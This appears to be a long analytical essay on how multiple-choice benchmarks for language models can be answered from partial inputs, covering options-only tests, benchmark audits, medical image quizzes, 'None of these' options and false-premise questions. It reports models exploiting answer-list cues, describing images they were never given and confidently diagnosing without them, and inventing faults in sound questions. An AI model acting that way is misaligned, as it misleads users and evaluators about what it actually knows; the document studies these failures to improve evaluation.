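A right answer about the apple core therefore does not break the sanity expectation, which covers only trivially insufficient inputs. These four options support a good guess, though not certainty. Answering with 99% confidence would still be a fault, because the reader's evidence justifies only about 60%. If the options were four consecutive years, a reader would have almost no basis for choosing, and high accuracy over many such items would suggest that the model was relying on artifacts or memory.

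The answer alone does not show how a model reached it. A model that has no information about decay could also pick the apple core, because it is the only option that isn't a container.

### What reasoning models write down

When models reason in writing before they answer, the reasoning gives some evidence of how they choose. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 models only the answer options for 1,000 questions from each of ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA, a graduate-level benchmark. All 12 scored well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. Reasoning significantly raised accuracy in 25 of the 36 combinations of model and dataset when the models saw the question, but in only 15 when they saw just the options. When they answered without reasoning, three models scored about as well on SuperGPQA from the options alone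 as they did with the question.

The researchers sorted 180 pieces of three models' written reasoning about ARC items by strategy. The models recalled facts about the options, ruled out false statements, looked for patterns and guessed the missing question. They also used shallow cues, for example picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. Shallow cues were more common in wrong answers than in right ones. On ARC, when a model guessed the question, its guess matched the original 83% of the time if it chose the right option and 9% of the time if it chose a wrong one.

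A model's written reasoning can differ from the process that produced its answer, so Balepur and colleagues ran three checks. The models mostly gave the same answers with reasoning as without it, GPT-5 could predict more than 90% of their answers from the reasoning, and the models mentioned cues that the researchers had planted, such as duplicated options. The researchers treat the reasoning as "soft evidence", which seems right. The checks show that the reasoning is consistent with the answer, but a model could choose an option because of a cue and then write a question to suit it. The gap between 83% and 9% doesn't rule this out, because a question written to suit the right option will resemble the original more often than one written to suit a wrong option.

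Changing an item and watching the answer is better evidence. One ARC item asks what could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction (one that gives off heat), and the options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the car engine and wrote that the other things belonged in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the car engine with a gas stove, Gemini wrongly chose the glass bottle, as the only thing not used to heat or preserve food. It had picked the new odd one out, as its first stated reason would predict. This is only one item, but the same test would work on many.

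### A flawed item and a flawed model

When a model answers correctly from a partial input, the fault may lie in the item, the model, both or neither. An item is flawed if someone can answer it without the knowledge it is supposed to test. The car engine item is flawed because a pupil who has never heard of exothermic reactions could choose the only option that doesn't belong in a kitchen. The apple core item has the same weakness.

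A model is flawed if it follows such a cue when the question calls for a different answer. The options-only test cannot detect this flaw, because it never shows the model the question. To detect it, a tester has to keep the options and change the question. If the apple core question becomes "Which of these would shatter if you dropped it?", the answer should change to the glass bottle. A model that still chooses the apple core is ignoring the question, while one that switches may have no fault, even if it can answer the original item from the options alone. Balepur and colleagues similarly recommend building datasets with pairs of nearly identical questions that have different answers.

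How easily an item can be answered from its options alone also depends on the model being tested. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) tried to remove such items from a Ukrainian exam for judges with 11,990 four-option items. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered each item eight times without the question, with the options in a random order each time, and got 38.3% right. Ovcharov discarded every item that Haiku answered correctly at least five times. Haiku's accuracy on the remaining 8,128 items was 20.4%. GPT-5.6, which was not used to select the items, still got 51.5% of them right without the questions.

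Many options in this exam are legal statements that make sense on their own. One item asks what a child under 14 may do independently. The correct option is to perform "minor everyday transactions", and a distractor replaces the law's "minor" with "various". Someone who knows the civil code might recognise the genuine phrase without seeing the question, which would show legal knowledge but not the ability to apply it to a question. Ovcharov did not test people, so nobody knows how a qualified judge would score from the options alone.

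A model can score above chance without the questions by favouring one letter. Llama 3.1 8B got 29.2% this way, but it answered "A" on 92% of the items, and "A" is the most common right answer. Ovcharov corrected for this by putting the right option in each of the four positions in turn, so that a model that ignores the content averages 25% whichever letter it favours. After the correction, GPT-5.6 was 26.5 points above chance, Gemini 3.1 Pro 24.0, GPT-5.4 10.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 8.1. The other 14 models were within about three points of chance.

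The same test on LEXam, another set of law exams, gave chance-level results. Its options are references such as "i and iii", which mean nothing without the statements in the question. How well a model can answer from the options alone therefore depends on whether the item's format leaves clues in them and how well the model can use those clues.

### How auditors find flawed items

*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to look for three kinds of flaw: items that appear online, options that allow a shortcut, and breaches of 19 rules for writing exam questions. To find shortcuts, it has three models answer from the options alone and guess the question. It flags a shortcut only if the models find the right answer and their guess does not match the real question.

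In the researchers' example, one option is a soda can and the others are Styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model that picks the soda can because it is the only drink has used a shortcut, but one that works out from the options that the question is about recycling has not. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, making this distinction lowers the apparent rate of shortcuts from 83% to 6%.

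However, a correctly guessed question is a better defence of the model than of the item, because an item whose options reveal the question still doesn't test whether anyone can read the question. The rule also depends on which guess the model happens to write down. A model that chose the soda can because it was the only drink could still write a question about recycling.

BenchMarker's agreement with people varies by type of flaw. The table shows the language model with the highest kappa for each type. Accuracy is the share of the model's judgements that matched the human ones.

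| Flaw | Accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 82% | 0.61 |
| Item appears online | 71% | 0.44 |
| Writing error | 82% | 0.53 |

Accuracy alone would be misleading here, because a program that never reported a shortcut would agree with the human labels 64% of the time but have a kappa of 0. The kappa of 0.61 is also weaker evidence than it appears, because the people who labelled shortcuts judged whether the guessed question matched the real one, not whether the options gave the answer away. One of the researchers did most of the labelling, and another checked a sample of 50 items for each type of flaw.

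Balepur and colleagues audited 12 benchmarks and found that shortcuts had little effect on how models compared. Removing the items flagged for shortcuts left the ranking of ten models unchanged, while removing items with two or more writing errors moved some models by up to two places. Repairs can introduce new faults. MMLU-Pro added distractors written by a language model, and the share of items that BenchMarker flagged as having more than one right answer rose from 10% to 22%. In one such item, about the change in an element's atomic number, the right answer is "zero" and a new distractor is "does not change".

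*Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (Song and Park, 2026) describes each item by two numbers, computed from the probabilities that three small open models assign to the options. The first is the probability of the model's favourite option, and the second, normalised residual entropy, measures how evenly the model spreads the remaining probability over the other options. If the favourite has 70% and the others have 10% each, the entropy is 1. If the others have 28%, 1% and 1%, it is about 0.27, because one option holds nearly all of the remaining probability.

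Plotting these two numbers for every item gives the "landscape" of a benchmark. The landscape is not very useful for finding bad items, because the models hardly agreed about which items had high residual entropy. The average correlation between pairs of the small models ranged from 0.03 to 0.18, depending on the benchmark. Song and Park therefore use the landscape only to compare whole benchmarks.

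To find individual flawed items, they replaced all the distractors with the names of cities. This is a monotonicity test used to check the items instead of the models. Almost any question should become easy when the wrong options are Paris, Seoul and Tokyo, so a wrong answer suggests that the item is flawed. They also tested the models with every word of the question masked. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

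| Benchmark | Unchanged | Question masked | Cities as distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 91.4 | 40.5 | 99.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 83.4 | 26.7 | 99.1 |
| HellaSwag | 73.3 | 58.0 | 98.5 |
| MMLU | 60.2 | 32.5 | 98.6 |

The researchers reviewed 30 items that the models still got wrong with city names among the options. In 21 of them, the replacement had caused the failure, so the expectation that the item should become easier was wrong. Fifteen of these were negative questions such as "Which of these is not part of an atom?", to which Paris is a good answer. In the other six, a city happened to fit, as Tokyo did for a question about where to get blowfish.

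The remaining nine had possible faults of their own. In one, about rolling a die, the right answer was "6-Jan" because spreadsheet software had turned 1/6 into a date. In another, the answer key listed the destruction of the ozone layer as a biotic factor, meaning one that involves living things.

Song and Park checked the method against expert labels for 373 MMLU items, nine of which the experts had judged flawed. The city test flagged two items, both among the nine. Adding a language model that looked for unclear wording raised the number flagged to 11, of which four were among the nine. The method can help reviewers decide where to look first, but it missed more than half of the known flaws. It is also unsuited to finding options that give the answer away, since an item with an obvious right answer will pass easily when the distractors are cities.

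### Pooling the options of several questions

Besides removing bad items through auditing, a tester can make the options less helpful. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) combines the options from several questions about the same passage into one list, and the model has to assign a different option to each question. With five four-option questions, a random guesser gets the whole group right about once in 1.9 million attempts, compared with once in 1,024 in the usual format.

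All 11 text models scored lower on QuALITY, a benchmark with long passages. Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 95.5% to 92.3%, and Qwen2.5-7B from 70.4% to 46.7%. Fewer lucky guesses alone cannot explain Qwen's larger fall. If it knew 60.5% of the answers and guessed the rest, it would score 70.4% with four options and about 62% with twenty. Eltahir and colleagues' explanation is that a model can often rule out three weak distractors without recognising the right answer, but the pool makes this harder by adding options that are plausible for related questions. When they instead filled the pool with answers to unrelated questions, every text model did at least as well on QuALITY as in the usual format, so the longer list did not itself cause the loss.

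When options are pooled, an option written for one question may also answer another, so the researchers used three language models to look for such cases. Pooling did not make models depend more on the passage. Without the passage, the models lost an average of 43% of their accuracy on RACE in the usual format and 37% with pooled options.

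## Medical exams with weaker distractors and missing images

Some exam questions come with a picture instead of a passage, and a tester can remove or replace the picture. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) did this with medical exams in *The Illusion of Readiness*, as part of a series of stress tests on GPT-5 and five other models that accept both text and images. They concluded that high scores hide "brittleness and shortcut learning". In one test, accuracy fell when they replaced all the distractors with irrelevant ones, which looks like a breach of the monotonicity expectation.

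### Questions that need the picture

The main tests use the Image Challenge of the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), a public quiz in which readers choose among five answers. Clinicians selected 175 questions they agreed nobody could answer without the picture. In a typical question, the only text is "What is the diagnosis?" and the options are carcinoid syndrome, dermatomyositis, endocarditis, lichen planus and porphyria. The right answer is dermatomyositis, an inflammatory disease of the skin and muscles. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

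| Model | With the image | Without the image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.3 | 37.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.4 | 37.1 |
| o3 | 61.7 | 37.7 |
| o4-mini | 58.9 | 33.7 |
| GPT-4o | 46.3 | 3.4 |

A random guesser would get about 35 of the 175 questions right, and between 25 and 45 in 95% of attempts. GPT-5 got 66 right without seeing a picture, which is too many to explain by luck.

GPT-4o got only six right, because it often replied that it could not see an image and asked for a description. Accuracy counts a refusal as a wrong answer, so GPT-4o comes last, far below random guessing, although Gu and colleagues consider its behaviour more appropriate. A different scoring rule could reverse the order. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes a test in which a confident right answer earns full points, a confident wrong answer loses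 as many, and "I don't know" scores zero. If every answer counted as confident, GPT-5 would score −43 under this rule, with 66 right answers and 109 wrong ones. GPT-4o would score 6 if it refused every question it did not get right, and less if it guessed wrong on some of them. Gu and colleagues don't report how many wrong guesses it made.

Whether the other models should have refused is also debatable. The prompt introduced questions about "the provided image" and ended with an instruction to answer only with an option. An exam candidate whose paper was missing its pictures would probably complain, but one who had to tick a box would guess. Naming a diagnosis is therefore not a clear fault under these instructions, but the high accuracy of the guesses needs explaining.

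GPT-4o may have refused selectively. On a larger set of 743 NEJM questions, its accuracy fell from 66.9% to 37.3% without the images. On 1,141 questions from a similar quiz in the medical journal *JAMA*, it fell only from 69.9% to 68.9%. The clinicians judged most of the JAMA questions to be answerable from the text, so answering those and declining the others would be sensible. GPT-5 lost 13.3 points on the NEJM set and 3.7 on JAMA. The small losses on JAMA are weak evidence about whether a model can read images, because a good doctor's accuracy might fall just as little without them.

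### Where the good guesses come from

Gu and colleagues suggest that the models relied on how common each diagnosis is, on words that tend to occur together, or on memory of the quiz, which is available online. The options themselves may also hint at the answer. *PersianMedQA* (2025) reports that a Gemini 2.5 Flash model got 35.6% of Persian medical exam questions right from the four options alone, against a chance level of 25%. It did best on ethics, at 46.8%, where phrases such as "informed consent" often mark the right option. This result shows that medical options can hint at the answer, but not that the NEJM options do, because a list of five diseases contains no such phrases.

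A model's score without images also depends on the wording of the prompt. In *MIRAGE*, Asadi and colleagues (2026) found that newer models readily describe images they were not given, including signs of disease, and score high on medical benchmarks without any image. Scores dropped markedly when the researchers told the models that there was no image and asked them to guess, even though the questions contained the same information. Gu and colleagues' prompt presupposes an image, as did the prompts that produced the higher scores.

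As with missing passages, these scores do not measure how a model answers when it has the image. *Mirage Probes* (2026) labels an answer a "mirage" by comparing the model's responses with and without the image, and acknowledges that the label is only a proxy.

### Borrowed diagnoses

To test monotonicity, Gu and colleagues kept the right answer in each question but replaced one to four of the distractors with options from other questions in the same set. The results below are again accuracies in per cent.

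| Distractors replaced | GPT-5, image | GPT-5, no image | Gemini 2.5 Pro, image | Gemini 2.5 Pro, no image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.3 | 37.7 | 67.4 | 37.1 |
| 1 | 69.7 | 33.1 | 72.0 | 38.9 |
| 2 | 73.7 | 29.2 | 73.7 | 35.4 |
| 3 | 86.3 | 24.3 | 82.3 | 26.9 |
| 4 | 90.9 | 20.0 | 92.6 | 17.1 |

With the image, both models scored higher when the distractors were weaker, as the monotonicity expectation requires. Even GPT-4o rose from 46.3% to 84.0%. If the picture shows a rash, a hernia borrowed from another question is a much weaker distractor than lichen planus, which is also a skin disease. The gain shows only that the models can tell roughly what kind of picture they have, since distinguishing a skin photograph from a chest X-ray is enough to rule out many of the borrowed options.

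Without the image, accuracy fell to about chance. Monotonicity concerns distractors that a tester has made less likely to be correct. That condition fails here because, when the whole question is "What is the diagnosis?", a hernia is no less plausible than lichen planus. Gu and colleagues call the replacements "irrelevant" in their text and "plausible" in a table heading. Both words fit, because the replacements are irrelevant only when the model has the image.

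A sound reader with five unrelated diagnoses and no picture would have to guess, with an expected score of 20%. The models' results after full replacement are therefore correct behaviour, and their higher scores on the original lists are the odd result. Gu and colleagues take the drop in scores as evidence of a "brittle dependency on dataset artifacts". That reasonably describes how the models got 37.7%, but the return to 20% is not an additional failure.

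The fall also helps to identify the clue that the models had been using. If GPT-5 had favoured certain diagnoses because they are often correct in this quiz, much of its advantage should have survived, since the right answer was still there and most of the new distractors had presumably been wrong answers in the questions they came from. The advantage disappeared, so the clue probably lay in the original combination of options. GPT-5 may have memorised the published list along with its answer, or it may have learned to pick the option with the most in common with the others, which is a good guess when quiz writers choose distractors that resemble the right answer. The test can't separate these two possibilities.

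Partial replacement is harder to interpret. If one of five options is a hernia and the other four are skin conditions, a shrewd reader might suspect that the hernia was substituted and choose among the rest. Replacing one distractor could then raise the score even without an image. Scores rose slightly for Gemini and o4-mini and fell slightly for GPT-5 and o3.

The researchers combine their results into a robustness score, from which they subtract points for what they call fragility. The fragility for distractor replacement is:

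```
0.5 × (loss without the image when all four distractors are replaced)
  + 0.3 × (gain with the image when all four distractors are replaced)
  + 0.2 × (gain without the image when "Unknown" replaces one distractor)
```

The second term penalises a model for satisfying monotonicity. GPT-5 gained 24.6 points with the image, which adds 0.07 to its fragility. A model whose accuracy stayed at 66.3% when the distractors became absurd would get no such penalty and would count as more robust, although it would be worse at reading the questions.

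A better reason to worry about distractors is that a model may eliminate them for bad reasons. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) describes a test in which models had to give a reason for accepting or rejecting each option in 108 questions from the Spanish exam for specialist medical training. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, rejected at least one distractor for a wrong reason in 38% of its correct answers. Gemma-3-27B, a larger one, did so in 13%. The models were no less confident in these answers than in soundly reasoned ones. But asking for a reason for each option also changed some of the answers, so the reasons may not reflect how the models choose when they only have to name a letter.

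### The "Unknown" option

In another version, Gu and colleagues replaced one distractor with "Unknown". Without the image, "Unknown" looks like the right choice, and they mark it as correct in their printed examples. But in the results table, they count the original diagnosis as correct. A model that always chose "Unknown" would score 100% by the first answer key and 0% by the second.

Scored by the second key, GPT-5 rose from 37.7% to 42.9%, Gemini from 37.1% to 45.7% and o4-mini from 33.7% to 42.3%, but o3 fell from 37.7% to 34.3%. The researchers nevertheless describe a consistent improvement across all models and conclude that the models become more confident in the correct answer instead of abstaining.

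Some improvement would follow from arithmetic if a model simply never chose "Unknown". GPT-5 answered 62.3% of the questions wrongly. If its wrong answers were spread evenly over the four distractors, it had chosen the one that disappeared on 15.6% of the questions. It would now have to pick one of the four remaining diagnoses there, and would be right a quarter of the time by luck:

```
0.156 × 1/4 = 0.039
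```

This gives an expected rise of about four points, and more if the model guesses better than chance. GPT-5 rose by 5.1 points. The interesting result is that most models kept naming diagnoses even when the list let them decline. How often they chose "Unknown" would be a better measure of this than accuracy. In the three printed examples, GPT-4o chose "Unknown" once and refused twice, while the other four models named a disease every time.

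### How large a difference has to be

With only 175 questions, a model's accuracy would vary by several points from one sample of similar questions to another. The standard error measures this variation. For an accuracy p on n questions, it is:

```
standard error = √( p × (1 − p) / n )
```

For GPT-5's accuracy of 37.7%, the standard error is √(0.377 × 0.623 / 175) = 0.037, or 3.7 points. The difference between two independent accuracies has a larger standard error, the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. As a rule of thumb, a difference smaller than two standard errors could easily be chance. The table applies this rule to GPT-5.

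| Change to the questions | Change in accuracy | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Image removed | −28.6 | 5.1 |
| All distractors replaced, with image | +24.6 | 4.2 |
| All distractors replaced, no image | −17.7 | 4.7 |
| Options reordered, no image | −5.7 | 5.1 |
| Options reordered, with image | +4.6 | 5.0 |
| "Unknown" replaces a distractor, no image | +5.1 | 5.2 |

The first three changes are well beyond two standard errors, and the other three are about one. Gemini's 8.6-point gain with "Unknown" is also less than two standard errors.

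These standard errors are probably too large, because GPT-5 answered the same questions both times. McNemar's test accounts for this pairing by comparing only the number of questions that went from right to wrong with the number that went from wrong to right. Reordering the options without the image cost GPT-5 a net ten questions. If 15 became wrong and 5 became right, an imbalance at least that large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. If 30 became wrong and 20 became right, it would arise 20% of the time. Gu and colleagues publish only the totals, so readers can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

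After the options are reordered, a model should still choose the same diagnosis under its new letter. Gu and colleagues write that accuracy without the image fell for all models, but o4-mini scored 33.7% before and after reordering. A preference for one letter could not explain a fall, because the right answers are spread roughly evenly over the letters. If the falls for GPT-5, Gemini and o3 are real, memorisation of the quiz is a better explanation. The four different questions that the researchers print all list their options alphabetically, so a model that had seen the quiz might recognise that order and lose the cue after shuffling.

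The same caution applies to their finding that asking models to reason step by step lowered accuracy, except for o4-mini, which gained two to five points. They tested this on about 100 questions, and at that sample size an accuracy of 65% has a standard error of almost five points.

The choice of questions can also create a drop in accuracy. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* describes a test of 16 models on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, in which only the questions a model first answered correctly are perturbed. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly on every attempt. It will get about 80 right at first, and about 16 of those 80 wrong on a second attempt, even if the questions are unchanged. It would also get about 16 of the other 20 right the second time, but a tester who has discarded them won't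 see those gains. Repeating the unchanged questions would show how much of the drop comes from this variation.

### Swapped pictures

Gu and colleagues also chose 40 questions with answers closely tied to a visual feature, and replaced each picture with one showing a disease from the distractors. They left the text unchanged, and the expected answer became the disease in the new picture. The accuracies are all multiples of 1/120, which fits the three replacement pictures per question in the printed examples.

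| Model | Original picture | Replacement picture |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83.3 | 51.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.8 | 47.5 |
| o3 | 76.7 | 52.5 |
| o4-mini | 71.7 | 37.5 |
| GPT-4o | 36.7 | 41.7 |

GPT-5's fall of 31.7 points is too large to be chance. Its standard error is 5.7 points if the 120 cases are independent, and 9.9 if the three pictures for one question count as a single case. GPT-4o's gain of 5.0 points could easily be chance.

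GPT-5 found the new right answer in 62 of 120 cases when the pictures were replaced, so it was clearly using them. A model that ignored the new picture and repeated the original diagnosis would score zero, and one that guessed would score 20%. This counts against the researchers' conclusion that the models fail to revise their answers and rely on learned links between pictures and diagnoses. The robustness score doesn't reflect this result because it measures only the fall in accuracy. GPT-4o gets a perfect mark on this part because its accuracy didn't fall, even though it did worse than GPT-5 on the replacement pictures.

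The fall has at least two ordinary explanations. The models may have seen the original pictures with their answers during training, in which case 83.3% overstates how well they read images and 51.7% is closer to the truth. The replacement pictures may also be harder. The NEJM picks striking pictures for a quiz, while the researchers used Google's image search to find replacements that resembled the original. They checked by hand that each picture matched its label and acknowledge that the difficulty may have changed, but they did not test doctors on the new pictures. Comparing models with people is feasible, since *Multimodal Large Language Models Challenge NEJM Image Challenge* compared three models with human responses to 272 of the original cases.

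The wrong answers would help decide between these explanations, because a model that relies on a memorised answer should keep giving the original diagnosis. The three printed examples contain 45 answers to replacement pictures from five models. Eighteen are right, 12 repeat the original diagnosis and 15 name another disease. If the wrong answers had been spread randomly over the four wrong options, about seven would have repeated the original diagnosis, so the models may have some bias towards it, but that bias does not account for most of the errors. When the picture was supposed to show a cerebral aneurysm, all five models answered Paget disease, a bone disorder. This agreement suggests the picture was misleading, or at least hard. Three examples that the researchers selected can't settle the matter, but the full set of answers could.

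### When the right answer is "None of these"

The tests so far kept the right answer on the list or changed the picture so that a different answer became right. In *LANTERN*, Kodavali and Singh (2026) replaced the right answer in text-only questions with "None of these". In three other versions, they replaced a distractor with "None of these", "All of the above" or a combination such as "Both A and B". They tested 12 open models with up to 14 billion parameters. The table gives accuracy in per cent for three of these models on MMLU, where chance is 25%.

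| Change to the options | Expected answer | Phi-4 | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Gemma-7B-it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | – | 76.9 | 68.0 | 50.2 |
| A distractor becomes "None of these" | Same | 78.2 | 71.1 | 56.7 |
| A distractor becomes "All of the above" | Same | 74.7 | 62.7 | 54.6 |
| A distractor becomes "Both A and B" or similar | Same | 71.3 | 54.0 | 36.1 |
| The right answer becomes "None of these" | "None of these" | 33.8 | 14.8 | 5.7 |

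"None of these" is false when the right answer is on the list, so a reader who knows that answer has no reason to choose it. Most models improved slightly with this option. "Both A and B" is also false, because each question has exactly one right answer, but it may be a stronger distractor than the option it replaced. If A is right, "Both A and B" is half right, and a reader must know that B is wrong to reject it. A drop in accuracy with "Both A and B" therefore violates an invariance expectation but not a monotonicity expectation.

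Nine of the 12 models scored below chance when "None of these" was right. This suggests that they avoid the phrase, which would also explain why they improved when it was wrong. A model that never chose "None of these" would benefit when it was wrong and score zero when it was right. The improvement is therefore weaker evidence of good judgement.

On MUSR, a benchmark of reasoning about long stories, the preference was reversed. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct scored 34.4% on the unchanged questions, 13.8% when "None of these" was added as a wrong option, and 66.7% when the right answer was removed, making "None of these" correct. A tester who ran only the last version might mistake this preference for better reasoning. Kodavali and Singh attribute the pattern to a bias towards such phrases when a question has only two or three options. The differences are too large to be noise, since rebuilding the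 MMLU data with three random seeds gave average standard deviations of about one point or less.

However, the expected answer "None of these" is not always correct. If it replaces the apple core in the earlier question about which of four things will decay fastest, one of the three remaining containers must still decay faster than the other two, and a reader could reasonably choose that one. Medical exams contain many questions of this type because they ask for the most likely diagnosis or the best next step. The expectation is sound for a question such as "What is 7 × 8?", where every remaining option is false.

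A model can also pass this test by making a mistake. In *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways Questions Are Asked?* (2025), the option is "Something else". If a model miscalculates and its result is not on the list, it may choose "Something else" and be right by accident. About 11% of the GPT-4o outputs with an error in the reasoning or the final choice had wrong reasoning but correctly chose this option.

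Kodavali and Singh did not test large models, and size seems to matter. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) reports that every model tested lost accuracy in a format that can leave out the right answer, and that smaller models tended to lose more. It suggests that larger models can make better use of the options even when the right one is missing.

### No options at all

A tester can also delete all the answer options and ask the model to answer in its own words. The expected answer stays the same, but accuracy should be lower because the model can no longer recognise an answer it could not recall, or reach it by elimination. *From Small to Large* (2026) reports this test for twelve models on 2,576 medical questions from three benchmarks. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, and the change was significant for each model under McNemar's test. With this many questions, the standard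 error of a single accuracy is at most one percentage point.

Losing the chance to guess explains only a small part of the fall. If all the questions had four options and a model knew 76.4% of the answers and guessed the rest, it would score 82.3% with the options and 76.4% without them. The other 25 points or so must have other causes. Some questions, such as "Which of the following is true?", may make little sense without their options, and a grader may reject a correct answer that is worded unexpectedly. But recognising an answer is also a different skill from producing one, and doctors don't have a list of options when they see a patient. The gap between small and large models widened without the options, so multiple-choice scores understate the difference between them.

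### Tests on newer models

Gu and colleagues tested models from 2025 and earlier. In a June 2026 social media post, Topol (2026) pointed to a stress test of medical reasoning in *Nature Medicine* that sounds like a later version of their study and includes Claude 3.5. Asadi's results support the finding that models can score high without images. The X-ray test described by the Decoder includes GPT-5.6 Sol Pro and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, and human radiologists beat every model in it on the score that combines accuracy with confidence. Neither Asadi's work nor the X-ray test repeats the test in which distractors are replaced, whose interpretation is the most open to dispute.

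Tests that remove information are rare in medicine. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a review of robustness studies, found that 6% of them removed parts of the prompt, while 49% added misleading information. Experts took part in 58% of the studies. Without experts, a tester has little basis for claiming that a question needs its picture or that a distractor has become weaker.

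The closest thing to a check on newer models is an August 2026 data file from SAIL Lab (2026), which records tests of whether GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and others rely on the image. The questions are the 500 hardest from a larger set, so the rates are not typical of the benchmark. The lab repeated the test under the same conditions only for gpt-5-mini, and notes that it has no estimate of how much the other models' answers vary between identical runs. It also corrected an earlier version of the file, which had listed gpt-5-mini's answers as GPT-5.6 Sol's.

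## Refusing questions that have no answer

A multiple-choice exam forces a model that lacks the necessary information to guess, so in earlier tests the sanity expectation was a score near chance. A model that writes its own reply can instead say that it doesn't know, point out a mistake in the question, or ask for what is missing, as GPT-4o did when testers withheld the images from medical questions. When a question has no answer, the model should give one of these replies rather than guess, so testers count how often it declines or corrects the question instead of comparing its accuracy with chance.

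### Word salad, missing information and false premises

Questions can lack an answer for different reasons, which call for different replies. These examples use the passage in which Marta reaches the harbour at half past eight and Anton at nine.

| Problem | Question | A good reply |
|---|---|---|
| Word salad | "Ferry the who half harbour?" | Ask what the user meant |
| Missing information | "How did Marta travel to the harbour?" | Say that the passage doesn't tell |
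| False premise | "Why did Anton arrive before Marta?" | Say that Marta arrived first |

"I can't answer that" would be an adequate reply to word salad or to a question with missing information, but a poor reply to a question with a false premise, because the user would still believe the premise that Anton came first.

*Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (Du and Hu, 2026) adds structurally impossible questions, for which a formal rule excludes any answer. For example, the cotangent of −540° is undefined, but a model may reply that it is 0. The tester can prove that such a question has no answer, whereas a false premise depends on facts about the world and on how one reads the question. The paper's example of a false premise is "Why is CO₂ composed of oxygen?" Carbon dioxide does contain oxygen, so a model that explained the chemistry would hardly deserve to fail.

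### Telling a model to look for false premises

*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) distinguishes giving a wrong answer to an answerable question from answering a question that has no answer. Developers often try to prevent both failures by making a model decline when its confidence is low. Wagner tested five open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters on SelfAware, a benchmark of answerable and unanswerable questions. Confidence was higher for right answers than for wrong ones, but it barely distinguished questions the model got wrong from questions nobody could answer. The distinction matters because a user could look up the answer to a hard question but not to an unanswerable one.

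Wagner therefore trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's hidden state (the numbers it computes while processing a prompt) before the model writes anything. The next table compares the probe with other signals, giving the range of AUROC across the five models. AUROC is the probability that a signal ranks a randomly chosen sound question above a randomly chosen flawed one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

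| Signal | SelfAware | CREPE |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the answer | 0.54–0.67 | 0.50–0.58 |
| Asking the model whether it can answer correctly | 0.59–0.88 | 0.54–0.66 |
| The words in the question, without any model | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Probe | 0.97–0.99 | 0.69–0.73 |

The probe looks nearly perfect on SelfAware, but a classifier given only the question's words also does well there, because the unanswerable questions differ from the answerable ones in source and subject. CREPE is a fairer test because all its questions come from one Reddit forum, where people ask for simple explanations. About a quarter of them rest on a false premise. The probe still outperforms the word-only classifier on CREPE, but it makes many more mistakes than on SelfAware.

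In a pilot experiment, Wagner used the probe to decide when Llama-3.1-8B should question a premise. The test set had 120 false-premise and 120 sound questions from CREPE, none of them used to train the probe. The standard prompt asked for an answer. The challenge prompt added that the model should point out any false assumption instead of answering. In the routed version, the 35% of questions that the probe rated most suspect got the challenge prompt and the rest got the standard one. For comparison, Wagner also computed the result of giving the challenge prompt to a random 35%. The table shows the percentage of questions whose premise the model contested, both in this experiment and in a repeat on Qwen2.5-7B.

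| Who gets the challenge prompt | Llama, false premise | Llama, sound | Qwen, false premise | Qwen, sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No question | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Every question | 74 | 57 | 76 | 78 |
| A random 35% | 26 | 20 | 27 | 27 |
| The 35% chosen by the probe | 42 | 14 | 41 | 16 |

The models might object more often in ordinary use than the zeros in the first row suggest. The standard prompt asked for an answer "in a few words" and Wagner cut replies off after 24 tokens, which left little room for an objection. The program that counted objections also recognised only explicit denials.

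When told to challenge false assumptions, Llama also invented faults in sound questions. For instance, it claimed that "Neosporin is not an antibiotic", though it is an antibiotic ointment. Wagner concludes that the instruction makes the model more likely to object but no better at telling which premises are false. That fits Qwen, which objected to sound questions at least as often as to flawed ones. But it slightly understates Llama's ability to tell the two apart, since Llama's 17-point difference between them is almost three standard errors.

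Routing with the probe reduced Llama's false alarms from 57% to 14%, but most of this reduction came from using the challenge prompt less often. Sending the same share of questions to that prompt at random would have reduced false alarms to 20%. Compared with random routing, the probe lowered false alarms by another six points and raised the share of false premises contested from 26% to 42%. The 35% limit on using the challenge prompt also restricted how many false premises Llama could contest. Even a perfect probe could have sent only 84 of the 120 false-premise questions to the prompt, and if Llama contested 74% of those, it would have contested about 52% of all the false premises.

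The probe raised the share of challenges that are justified from 57% to 75%. Precision usually means this share, but Wagner writes that the probe roughly triples the precision of the challenges.

A model can also contest a false premise without correcting it. When Llama got the challenge prompt for every question, a program compared its objections to false premises with CREPE's reference corrections and could confirm only 53% of them. Some of the rest were wrong corrections, and some were probably right but worded differently from the references.

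### An answerable control for every flawed question

If Wagner had used only the false-premise questions, the challenge prompt would have looked like a success, raising the score from 0% to 74%. But a model that objected to every question would have scored 100%. To detect such a model, a tester needs controls, which are answerable questions that the model should answer normally.

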